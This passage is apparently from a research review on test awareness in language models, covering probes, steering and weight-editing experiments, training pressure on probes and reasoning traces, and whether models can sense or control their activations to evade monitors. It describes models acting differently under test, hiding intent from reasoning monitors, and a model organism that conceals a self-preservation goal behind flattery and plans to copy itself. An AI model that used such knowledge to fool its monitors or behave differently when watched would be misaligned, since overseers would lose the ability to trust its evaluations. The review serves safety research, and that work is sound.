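A successful steering experiment also does not show that the probe would detect test awareness when it occurs naturally. Steering works if later layers respond to a push along the probe's direction, but detection requires that recognizing a test move the score by more than other differences between prompts do. Suppose recognition raises a prompt's score by 1, while topic and layout spread scores with a standard deviation of 5. The AUROC is then only about 0.56, yet steering that adds 20 to the score could still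 change the model's answer.

### Compliance rises in some models and falls in others

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (later retitled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*), studied three open models of 32 billion parameters that had no special training to react to tests. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with one version in each pair naming a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously fictitious one. Another language model marked the passages of the studied models' reasoning that expressed suspicion of a test. A linear probe separated these passages from ordinary reasoning with 93–95% accuracy.

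That accuracy is weak evidence that the probe detects unverbalised test awareness, because the positive examples were passages that already discussed testing. The probe's direction may encode discussion of tests as much as the model's recognition that it is being tested.

Abdelnabi and Salem steered the models by editing their weights instead of their activations. They selected the 800 rows of feed-forward weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, and added or subtracted a multiple of that direction. Suppressing test awareness this way cut the share of HarmBench responses that verbalised it to zero in all three models, from 22.9% in QwQ-32B, 13.0% in Qwen3-32B and 7.1% in a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

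They measured compliance on 150 further pairs of requests, such as forging a transcript from Stanford and forging one from "Test University", by checking whether the model filled in the tool call that would carry out the request.

| Model | Institution named | Unsteered | Toward unaware | Toward aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Fictitious | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
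| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Fictitious | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distilled Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | Fictitious | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

With 150 requests of each kind, changes in compliance of less than roughly 7 to 11 percentage points could be chance if we treat the runs as independent samples. These include both of Qwen3's increases under "aware" steering and most of the decreases in the other two models under "unaware" steering. Among the larger changes, increasing test awareness made QwQ and the distilled model comply more with harmful requests, perhaps because they treated the requests as having no real consequences. Such models would look less safe in tests than they are. Only Qwen3 fits the usual worry that models behave more safely when they detect a test, since its compliance roughly doubled when Abdelnabi and Salem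 suppressed test awareness.

The Qwen3 result comes closest of these to showing that an ordinary open model needs the signal to behave well on tests. But the main results include no edits along unrelated directions, and the limit on edit strength was five times higher for suppression than for amplification. An edit that weakened refusals in general would produce the same numbers. Suppression did not raise compliance in the other two models, which is evidence that such edits don't weaken refusals in every model, but the side effect could be specific to Qwen3.

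### Making models mention tests more often

Heidari and colleagues tested whether their probe direction could produce verbalised test awareness, despite barely predicting it. They added the direction to the activations of four models, one layer at a time, on 1,000 MASK prompts, and had another language model grade the responses from 0 to 3 as before. The average grade rose by at most about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B Think and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B Think, from starting averages below 0.1. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, which returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and steering strength. The researchers excluded those responses.

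The direction clearly influences what these models write. But it came from prompts that mention an AI evaluator. A vector for the idea of an evaluator could make a model talk about evaluation even if it plays no part in how the model treats real tests. The vectors were also very strong, and in some runs their norm equalled that of the activations. Heidari and colleagues compared their classification and correlation results with random directions but don't describe doing so for steering. Steering toward deployment could not reveal much either, because there was almost no verbalised awareness to remove.

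In the Olmo checkpoints, the probe's direction hardly moved after supervised fine-tuning, but the peak steering effect kept growing with each later stage in the smaller model and rose again in the Think version of the larger one. This complicates the earlier picture of drift, because it shows that later layers can change how strongly they respond to a direction even when the direction stays the same.

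### Inhibiting test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran a suppression experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, and measured misaligned behaviour directly. It derived three vectors from paired prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that behave the same. Anthropic subtracted each vector from the model's activations at every layer, scaled to a tenth of their typical length. This was roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise odd outputs remained negligible. As controls, it used vectors from similarly structured pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

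The test was a set of automated audits in which the model faced simulated scenarios and a grader scored its conduct. Inhibiting any of the three vectors reduced verbalised test awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. The system card describes the increase as "modest" in one place and "moderate" in another, and gives the sizes only in charts. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Unprompted deception and cooperation with harmful system prompts rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the vectors inhibited, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

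This experiment tests the second premise more directly than the others, because it removes the signal from a capable model under test, and the model then behaves worse. Most of the model's good conduct survived, which suggests that its conduct depended only partly on the signal.

However, the test-awareness vector might increase cooperation with misuse because it happens to overlap with the model's refusal direction. Such an overlap would weaken refusals whether or not the model recognised a test. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studies vectors for traits with no explicit link to refusal and attributes changes in safety under steering to this kind of overlap. A sentence about a train is a poor control for the overlap, and it would be better to remove the overlap from the test-awareness vector and repeat the audits.

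UK AISI's Model Transparency Team found more reason for doubt when it repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that control vectors from unrelated pairs, such as pairs about where a book is placed, changed the rate of blackmail as much as the vectors meant to suppress test awareness. That article is an AI-generated summary of the team's post, so it deserves limited weight. If the finding is right, test awareness isn't needed to explain an effect of the size seen in GLM-5, and Anthropic's result depends on how much larger an effect its vectors had than the controls.

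### What a null result would show

If a developer subtracts the test-awareness direction during a safety test and the model behaves as before, the model may still use that direction. The subtraction may have been too small, or the model may have corrected for it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steered models sometimes correct themselves partway through a response, which they did not do in control trials without steering. The measure of behaviour may also be too coarse. On HarmBench, Abdelnabi and Salem's edits removed every remark about testing, but compliance, as graded by a language model, did not change significantly. They found the effects in the table above only after switching to tool calls, which a program could check. Averaging can also hide an effect if suspecting a test makes the model more careful on some prompts and less careful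 on others.

Showing that the same set-up can detect an effect known to exist would rule out most of these failures. Luo and colleagues did this for their own test by steering two models from English into French. For test awareness, the models built by Hua and Donnelly and their colleagues could be used for this check, though steering that is strong enough to change a behaviour trained in as a marker might still be too weak to change an ordinary behaviour.

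A null result that survived such checks would mean that the model's behaviour on that test does not depend on the direction the probe reads. The model might not act on test awareness at all, or it might act on a separate representation of it. Changing the prompt can help distinguish these cases, as it did for the exam questions in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment. If neither steering nor a convincing change of framing alters behaviour, the test result probably carries over to deployment, and the probe's reading matters little. If the change of framing alters behaviour but steering does not, the model is probably using an encoding that the probe does not read, so the probe could miss test awareness that the model was acting on.

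## Whether training pressure can move the signal out of a probe's reach

Fine-tuning changes how a model encodes test awareness even when no probe is used. Using a probe during training might make such changes more likely, or favour the ones that hide the signal. If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever the probe flags a test, the probe will probably stop flagging tests. Several different changes inside the model could explain this, and some are much worse for safety than others.

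### Three changes that quiet a probe

In the two-number model, test prompts average (3, 1), deployment prompts average (1, 1), and the probe flags any prompt whose first number is above 2.

Training might remove the awareness, so that tests average (1, 1) like everything else and the test results are valid.

Training might also change what the model does once it recognises a test. A probe can pick up deliberation about a test as well as recognition of one, and Abdelnabi and Salem's may do so. Suppose the probe's score averages 3 on tests and 1 otherwise, with recognition accounting for 0.8 of the gap and deliberation for the other 1.2. If the model stops deliberating, tests average 1.8 and the probe misses most of them, although the model still recognises them. This is harmless if the deliberation made the model behave better on tests. But if the better behaviour has become a habit that the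 test cue sets off directly, the model still behaves better on tests than elsewhere, and the developer has lost the probe's warning.

The last possibility is evasion, in which training changes the encoding so that tests average (1, 3) and later layers use the second number instead of the first.

Rebuilding the probe after training helps distinguish these cases. The new difference of means would be (0, 0) if the awareness is gone, (0.8, 0) if only the deliberation is gone, and (0, 2) if the encoding has moved. Real results would be messier, because a rebuilt probe may pick up layout and ordinary fine-tuning also rotates the direction.

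Whether training removes test awareness or re-encodes it depends on what else earns reward. If graders reward the caution that a model shows when it suspects a test, training favours re-encoding, because removing the awareness would lower the reward. If recognising tests earns no reward, there is no pressure to keep the signal. Even then, complete removal is hard for obvious tests, because a model that understands the sentence "this is an evaluation" has the information whether or not any reward depends on it.

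### Direct and indirect pressure

Training pressure is direct if the probe's score is part of the reward. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward might be

$$R(y) = R_{\text{task}}(y) - \lambda\, s(y),$$

where $s(y)$ is the probe's score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The usual reinforcement learning methods for language models then adjust the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

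$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$. This makes well-rewarded responses more likely. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied training against probes for deception. According to a literature review from July 2026, *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, they showed that the probe enters such an update only as a number that scales it. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for writing the same response with different activations. The pressure therefore acts on what the model writes, and its activations change as a side effect. That is some protection, but a limited one, since the side effects could still include a signal that the probe no longer reads.

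Pressure is indirect if developers use the readings to decide things such as which data to drop, which training environment to repair or which checkpoint to keep. It is weaker than direct pressure because the model receives far less information about the probe. Choosing one of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits ($\log_2 8$), whereas a reward scores every training episode. Selection can still mislead developers. Suppose ten checkpoints of the two-number model are equally aware of tests, but drift makes their average test scores vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the ten will average about 2.54. A developer who keeps the lowest-scoring checkpoint has cut the margin over the threshold almost in half without changing the model's awareness.

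Indirect pressure is also much harder to avoid, because a probe is of little use to a developer who never acts on its readings. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored internal features for a list of concepts that included test awareness, and flagged transcripts where a feature's peak was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It never used the features as a direct training signal, but it sometimes fixed training problems they revealed. In its alignment risk update for the model, Anthropic acknowledges the general danger that frequent iteration against an evaluation, with many adjustable choices, can have an effect similar to training on it. The company's stress test of its training monitor, which reads transcripts, gives this some support, because the monitor withstood single attempts to disguise known bad behaviour better than repeated attempts with feedback.

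Claude Opus 4.5 is an earlier example, although there the measurements of awareness came from the model's text. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic removed parts of its training that had accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests. Anthropic also stopped training on prompts resembling honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such prompts. But the awareness seems to have affected its behavior less. Steering against it made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more and had little effect on Opus 4.5. The commentary's tentative explanation is that Opus 4.5 depended less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. If so, training changed how the model used its awareness without removing it. However,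 Anthropic steered only at the middle layer, so the steering may have been too weak.

### Probes for other properties

Models can learn to evade probes when trained to do so. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers optimised or fine-tuned models for this purpose, and the models reshaped their activations so that probes missed them.

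This shows that evasion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is in ordinary development. The probes in this work have mostly targeted properties other than test awareness, such as deception or harmful content, and the models were rewarded for evading them. No published study appears to have trained a model directly against a probe for test awareness, so estimating the risk requires extrapolating from those other properties.

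The most informative case is a study by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat and penalised them when a probe detected deception. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* recounts that some models kept cheating and wrote text that the probe scored low. Training made honest behaviour much more likely when the penalty was large enough and was combined with a second penalty for straying from the original model. The honest models also passed as many coding tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study.

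In the same work, ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, lowered the AUROC of general deception probes on one of these tasks from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding a probe penalty did not make the drop larger. So if a probe fails after training that included a probe penalty, a developer can't conclude that the penalty caused the failure.

A new probe trained on examples from the coding task itself still detected the cheating perfectly, but general probes rebuilt after training failed too, so the choice of examples mattered. If test awareness behaves the same way, a probe rebuilt from the same 16 generic prompt pairs could wrongly indicate that the model has none, and the developer would need examples from the kind of test in question. It is also debatable whether the general probes were wrong. Over the training, the share of responses that defended the cheating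 as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The review takes this as support for the view that the models had come to represent the cheating as honest. If so, a deception probe arguably should not flag it, though the developer would still want to know about it.

The review attributes the differences between studies to how each study rewarded the model. Penalties tended to produce honesty when an honest response could earn as much reward as a dishonest one, but when the model was rewarded for exactly the behaviour the probe was meant to detect, it learned to evade the probe.

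A model would often lose nothing by not recognising a test, since it can solve a maths problem without working out who set it. But the cues that reveal a test are also useful for the task. For example, a model needs to see that a question is multiple-choice in order to answer with a letter. A model can stop deceiving people, but recognising a test is partly a matter of reading the prompt, which developers want it to do well.

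Probes for test awareness are also worse than the deception probes were before training. If a probe responds partly to layout, as Devbunova's standard probe did, the easiest way to lower its score may be to change how the model represents layout at the probed layer, which might hardly affect the model's recognition of tests. For both reasons, the deception results are probably too encouraging a guide to what would happen with test awareness.

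### Pressure on reasoning traces

Researchers have put training pressure on what models write about tests in their reasoning (their chain of thought, or CoT). OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had already found that penalising bad intentions in a model's reasoning improved behaviour when the pressure was mild, but that too much pressure led models to hide their intent and keep cheating.

An experiment from August 2026 applied the idea to two models that other researchers had built to behave differently under test. One was Hua and colleagues' model, which adds type hints to its code during evaluations. The other was a version of Qwen3-32B with a hidden persona whose main goal is to keep itself running, and which hides this goal behind extreme flattery whenever it suspects a test. The experimenters trained both models to prefer reasoning without remarks about being tested or deployed. They used about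 500 training examples for each model, none of which contained the behaviours or test cues that they measured afterwards.

In Hua and colleagues' model, the test behaviour mostly disappeared along with the remarks. When the prompt named the fictional evaluation company, the share of responses that mentioned an evaluation fell from 22% to about zero, and the share with type hints fell from 14% to 3%. When the prompt didn't name the company, the share with type hints fell from 6% to 1%. The gap in type hints between test and deployment, already small, shrank from eight percentage points to two.

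The Qwen model kept its test behaviour. After two passes through the training examples, the share of responses to test-like prompts that mentioned an evaluation had dropped from 99% to 67%, but the model still flattered the user in 86–89% of them. About 23% of responses now flattered the user without mentioning an evaluation, which none had done before training. The model's reasoning also predicted its behaviour less well. When the reasoning treated a test-like prompt as real, flattery followed 69% of the time, up from 19% before training. In some responses the model reasoned as if nobody was watching, even planning to copy itself elsewhere, and then wrote the same flattering answer it gives when it suspects a test.

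The difference probably comes from how the two models acquired their behaviour. A late stage of training had taught the Qwen model to flatter under test even with its reasoning switched off, and it did so about 100% of the time. With reasoning off, Hua and colleagues' model used type hints no more often under test than in deployment. Training pressure on the reasoning could therefore change the behaviour of Hua and colleagues' model, which depended on reasoning, but not that of the Qwen model. The models differ in other ways too, and the training damaged both. About 17% of responses from Hua and colleagues' model and 12% from the Qwen model never finished, up from 3% and 0.2%, and the researchers left these out of the rates. Nobody knows which of the two is more like a frontier model that has picked up test awareness on its own.

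The Qwen result is the closest published parallel to a silenced probe, because a warning sign became rarer and the behaviour it warned of continued. But the parallel is only partial:

- Reasoning text is something the model writes, and training acts directly on the probability of each word. Activations change only as a by-product, and other computations may depend on them.
- The model reads its own reasoning and can use it in the answer. Deleting a thought about a test can therefore delete a step on the way to the behaviour, which seems to be what happened in Hua and colleagues' model. A probe's score never goes back into the model.
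- Developers can rebuild a probe after training or try another layer. If a computation has moved out of the text and into the activations, no monitor that reads only the reasoning will find it.

Probe scores and a model's remarks about tests also can't substitute for each other. Heidari and colleagues found only a weak correlation between them, no stronger than random directions gave, even when they took the activations at the end of the response, after the model had written any such remarks. Nobody measured the Qwen model's activations in the August experiment, so its flattery might come from recognising a test or from a reflex triggered by certain words.

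### Reasoning text in the reward at Anthropic

Training has also put pressure on frontier models' reasoning text by accident. The system card for Mythos Preview mentions an incident that could have influenced how the model uses its reasoning, and refers readers to the risk update. There Anthropic explains that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and maths environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separately, Anthropic used filters with access to reasoning on some of the example answers it took from earlier models. Anthropic says these are the only two exceptions to its practice of not training against monitors of reasoning or activations. Both involve text, so by this account no probe reading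 entered the reward.

Anthropic does not know whether the error changed the model's reasoning much. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt the model's performance on maths problems, so the reasoning did not contain a hidden code there. But the model completed a secret side task without detection in about 3.8% of long-reasoning runs on a test called SHADE-Arena, up from about zero for earlier models. Anthropic describes this as a modest but notable gain in control over what the reasoning reveals. A more capable model might have improved that much without the error. Nothing in the update suggests that the reward code checked for remarks about tests, but some of it consisted of preference models, which score how good a response seems, and these could have given lower scores to responses containing such remarks.

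*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent accident of its kind. A previous error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have revealed the larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, 100 random samples would miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries ($0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002$). The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

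Fixing such errors may not remove most of the pressure. Redwood Research guesses that they are not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's. Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so training that polishes the answers may also polish the reasoning. Anthropic raises a similar possibility. It adds that Mythos Preview first learned from the reasoning of earlier models, whose lineage goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could keep reasoning text away from the reward code in every new run and still pass on the effects of older pressure.

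### Whether to train on internals at all

Some researchers want developers to use interpretability tools, including probes, only to check models. They cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) applies the law to probes, since a monitor used as a training target may stop being reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique", and others have adopted the name. If a developer trains a model until its deception probe stops flagging deception, the lack of flags is no longer evidence of honesty, and the developer may have no other way to check.

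*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* accepts that this worry is serious but sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid training on internals. Developers already face the same problem with behaviour, which they both train on and use to judge the result. The post argues for doing the research because the answer depends on empirical facts that nobody knows yet. A critic replied in the comments that the real objection was to a company being paid to help frontier developers train on internals while alignment still needs those tools as a held-out test.

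Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes in *Intentional design* to use them to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. The essay attributes many earlier failures to methods that worked against what training was teaching the model. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports a first result, in which probes were used to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing claims it had made up. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, the model became 58% less likely to hallucinate when run together with the probes, and the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. Goodfire computed the rewards by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so drift in the model being trained could not distort their readings. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a company that sells this approach, and a model can avoid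 false claims quite easily by admitting that it doesn't know.

The July review takes a middle position. It would accept training on a probe if the developer keeps other measures, uncorrelated with that probe, to use as checks. It also favors training on probes over training on monitors of reasoning text, because developers can hold some probes back and build new ones.

Much then depends on how independent the held-back probes are. Suppose training lowers the first probe's score on tests by 2 by moving the activations along that probe's direction. A second probe whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the first will drop by 1.8, so it is barely a separate check. The score of a probe at right angles to the first won't change. But even probes at right angles can fail together if both rely on the same feature of the prompts, such as benchmark formatting. According to the review, researchers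 don't yet understand these correlations well.

The case for training on a model's internals is weaker for test awareness than for hallucination. False claims are harmful in themselves, whereas recognising a test does harm only if the model acts on it. Penalising the recognition also targets the sign that would have alerted the developer. It would make more sense to train against differences in behaviour between tests and ordinary use.

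*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* suggests training a model to act the same way in openly hypothetical scenarios as in real ones. A commenter objected that this could teach the model to notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and proposed rewarding only the final action so that the model could write freely about the test. Another reply pointed out that if the model takes every training example for a test, it will already behave consistently across them, and the training will have nothing to correct.

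## Whether self-knowledge gives a model control over its own signals

Training can move a signal to where a probe doesn't detect it, even if the model has no information about probes. The other route to evasion is activation control, in which the model hides the signal by changing its own activations. In the two-number model, a benchmark question produces (3, 1), and the probe flags any prompt whose first number is above 2. To evade the probe on its own, the model would have to lower the first number to 2 or less while it works on the question. It would also have to keep its recognition of the test somewhere else, for instance by raising the second number.

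### What a model would need

Five things would have to be true of the model at the same time:

1. It knows that developers read its activations.
2. It knows roughly what they are looking for.
3. It can change the activations that the probe reads.
4. It can still use its recognition of the test after hiding it.
5. It has a reason to hide it.

A model can't evade a probe unaided if any of these is missing. For example, if it can't use what it has hidden, it behaves as it would in deployment, so the test is still valid.

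### What situational awareness supplies

Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness includes knowing how developers monitor models and applying that knowledge to oneself. Papers about probes for test awareness are public, as are the Anthropic system cards that describe monitoring internal features. A model trained on recent text could therefore learn that developers read activations and look for test awareness in them.

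A model could learn only roughly what a probe detects. Developers compute a probe's direction from the model's own activations, so its training text is very unlikely to contain that direction. A correct description of the probe in words can also mislead the model. If a probe responds mainly to exam-style layout, as Devbunova's standard probe did, a model that stopped representing the idea of a test would still trigger it, so in this respect a poor probe is harder to evade on purpose than a good one.

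Knowing what an instrument measures doesn't give someone control over the measured quantity. A person who knows that a polygraph records sweating does not sweat less because of it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposed testing whether a model can use such knowledge to control what a probe reads, by checking whether the probe loses accuracy once the model knows about it and whether the model still does its task as well. The paper notes that a model could hide this ability by underperforming on the check.

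### Sensing an internal state

A model does not see its probe score during a safety test, so it would have to sense its own activations to find out whether an attempt to lower the score had worked.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can detect concepts injected into their own activations. He told each model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, steered it with a vector for a word such as "bread", and asked whether it noticed anything. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, because afterwards it could have inferred the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in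 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

In another experiment, the models seemed to check their own activations without being asked. Lindsey made the model appear to have said an unrelated word, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But when he had injected the word's vector into the activations before it, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for saying it.

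In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control runs and Llama gave none in 50, but with so few runs, their true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% and 6%. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, which Qwen did correctly in at most 13.9% of trials and Llama in at most 12.9%.

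Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had partly sensed the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it. Three further experiments changed one ability more than the other:

- Putting the injected word into the model's earlier reply raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4.
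- Stopping the steering at the end of the prompt left detection almost unchanged. At later layers, it sharply reduced how often Qwen mentioned the concept.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer.

These results suggest that correct naming happens mostly because continued steering pushes the word into the model's output.

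Even the detection figures may be too high. With one combination of layer and strength, the steered Qwen model also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate was higher than both figures in those conditions. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which looks like a general tendency to say yes.

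In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B and also found that detection and naming are largely separate. Many small internal features respond to an injected vector, each to a different kind of disturbance. Together they suppress a set of later "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer no. The feed-forward part of layer 45, out of 62, mattered most for detection. When the researchers replaced its output with the average from runs without steering, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. Naming relied mostly on later layers.

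Whether models detect only an anomaly is not settled. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) say in *Latent Introspection* that their experiments do not establish whether detection and naming share a mechanism.

If the idea is right, this kind of sensing would do little to help a model evade a probe. A model that recognises a test in the normal way has had nothing injected, so there may be no anomaly to detect. Even if the model sensed something unusual, it would not know whether a probe could detect its test awareness.

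These detection rates are probably a lower limit. Macar and colleagues raised detection in Gemma from 10.8% to 63.8% by removing the direction associated with refusals, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't used to train the vector, with no false alarms. Gemma could therefore detect much more than its ordinary answers showed.

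Information about introspection may also help models detect injections. Macar and colleagues report that in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how introspection works. Part of such a rise may occur because the model becomes more likely to say yes in general, since its answers to confusing control questions also shifted in some conditions, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

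### Changing an internal state

Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising Opus 4.1 a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. A sentence that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums", had a weaker effect or none, so the instruction had an effect beyond putting the word in the prompt.

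Kowalski and colleagues turned this task into the Activation Controllability Benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. They used ten concrete concepts, including bread and volcanoes, and measured how strongly each one appeared in the residual stream while the model copied a neutral sentence. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the concept's strength with no instruction, except for the intensity row, which gives a rank correlation.

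| What the model could do | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the concept above its ordinary level | 0.74 | 8.14 | 16.06 |
| Push it below its ordinary level | −0.35 | 0.21 | 1.45 |
| Match four stated levels of intensity | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Confine it to one part of the sentence | −0.22 | 3.24 | 6.77 |
| Raise it even on the weakest type of word | −0.54 | 1.31 | 4.03 |
| Confine it to a chosen layer | −0.035 | 0.012 | 0.054 |

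Most models could greatly raise a concept on command, but hardly any could push it below its ordinary level. Even the median score of 0.21 may not reflect a real ability, because scoring each model on its best layer makes the result slightly positive by chance. No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer.

The benchmark combines the six results into one score. Each result $s_i$ is first divided by a reference value $D_i$ that stands for full control, and then

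$$p_i = \frac12 + \frac{s_i}{2D_i}, \qquad S = 2\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{6} p_i\Big)^{1/6} - 1 .$$

A model scores 0 if it has no control on any measure ($p_i = 0.5$ throughout) and 1 if it has full control. Scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. They showed no clear link to model size, and the largest model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.271. In most families, newer models scored lower.

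A model could score high without being able to evade a probe. Suppose a model did perfectly on four measures but could neither push a concept below its ordinary level nor choose a layer. Its score would be $2 \times (1/4)^{1/6} - 1$, or about 0.59, which is higher than that of any model tested. The score therefore mostly ranks models by how well they can display a concept when told to. Gemma 4 31B was by far the best at pushing concepts down, yet it scored only 0.249.

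Two Olmo models gained control over their activations during training, although no stage of training targeted it. The control score was between about 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training, about 0.38 in the base models, and 0.42 and 0.40 in the final 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following and better introspection both contributed to the rise. The estimates have no error margins, and the researchers discarded trials in which the model copied the sentence badly, including more than half of the trials at one checkpoint. If the rise is real, a model could gain control over its activations even if its developer never used probes in training.

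Sensing and changing activations seem to be separate abilities. Macar and colleagues found that the same 32-billion-parameter Olmo line could tell injected concepts from control trials only after preference optimisation, but most of the rise in its ability to control activations had already happened by then. Qwen3-235B had the highest detection rate in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, but it scored only 0.268 on the control benchmark and was worse than most models at suppressing concepts.

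### Control without a name for the target

The prompt names the concept in both Lindsey's task and the benchmark. In neurofeedback experiments, the model gets only a score or label computed from its activations and has to work out how to change it.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used this approach and reported that models could control their activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the models may have learned just from the text. If sentences about kind acts have one label and sentences about cruel acts have another, a model can get the first label by writing about kindness, as could anyone who read the examples. Aoki and colleagues therefore made four models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score whose meaning they did not know.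 Of 120 comparisons, half of which measured the model's own reports, 45 showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction. All the effects were small and inconsistent across models. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45 and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6. The researchers add that failure on their task does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection by having one model write sentences that were scored using another model's activations. When Gemma-4-31B was scored on its own activations, it moved the score by 24 points, on a scale where nearly all reference sentences fall within a 100-point range. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it was at least partly learning which sentences score well.

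With the sentence fixed, three of ten models still showed some control. The difference in score between trying to raise it and trying to lower it was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Explaining how the score worked did not change the result for the two Qwen models, which is further evidence that knowing about a measurement does not give a model control over it.

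Control therefore seems much stronger when the model has a name for the target. Most of the scores in Baldelli and colleagues' experiment used directions chosen to have no obvious meaning. Test awareness is easy to name, as bread is, so the very small neurofeedback effects may understate the risk.

### Using a fact while hiding it

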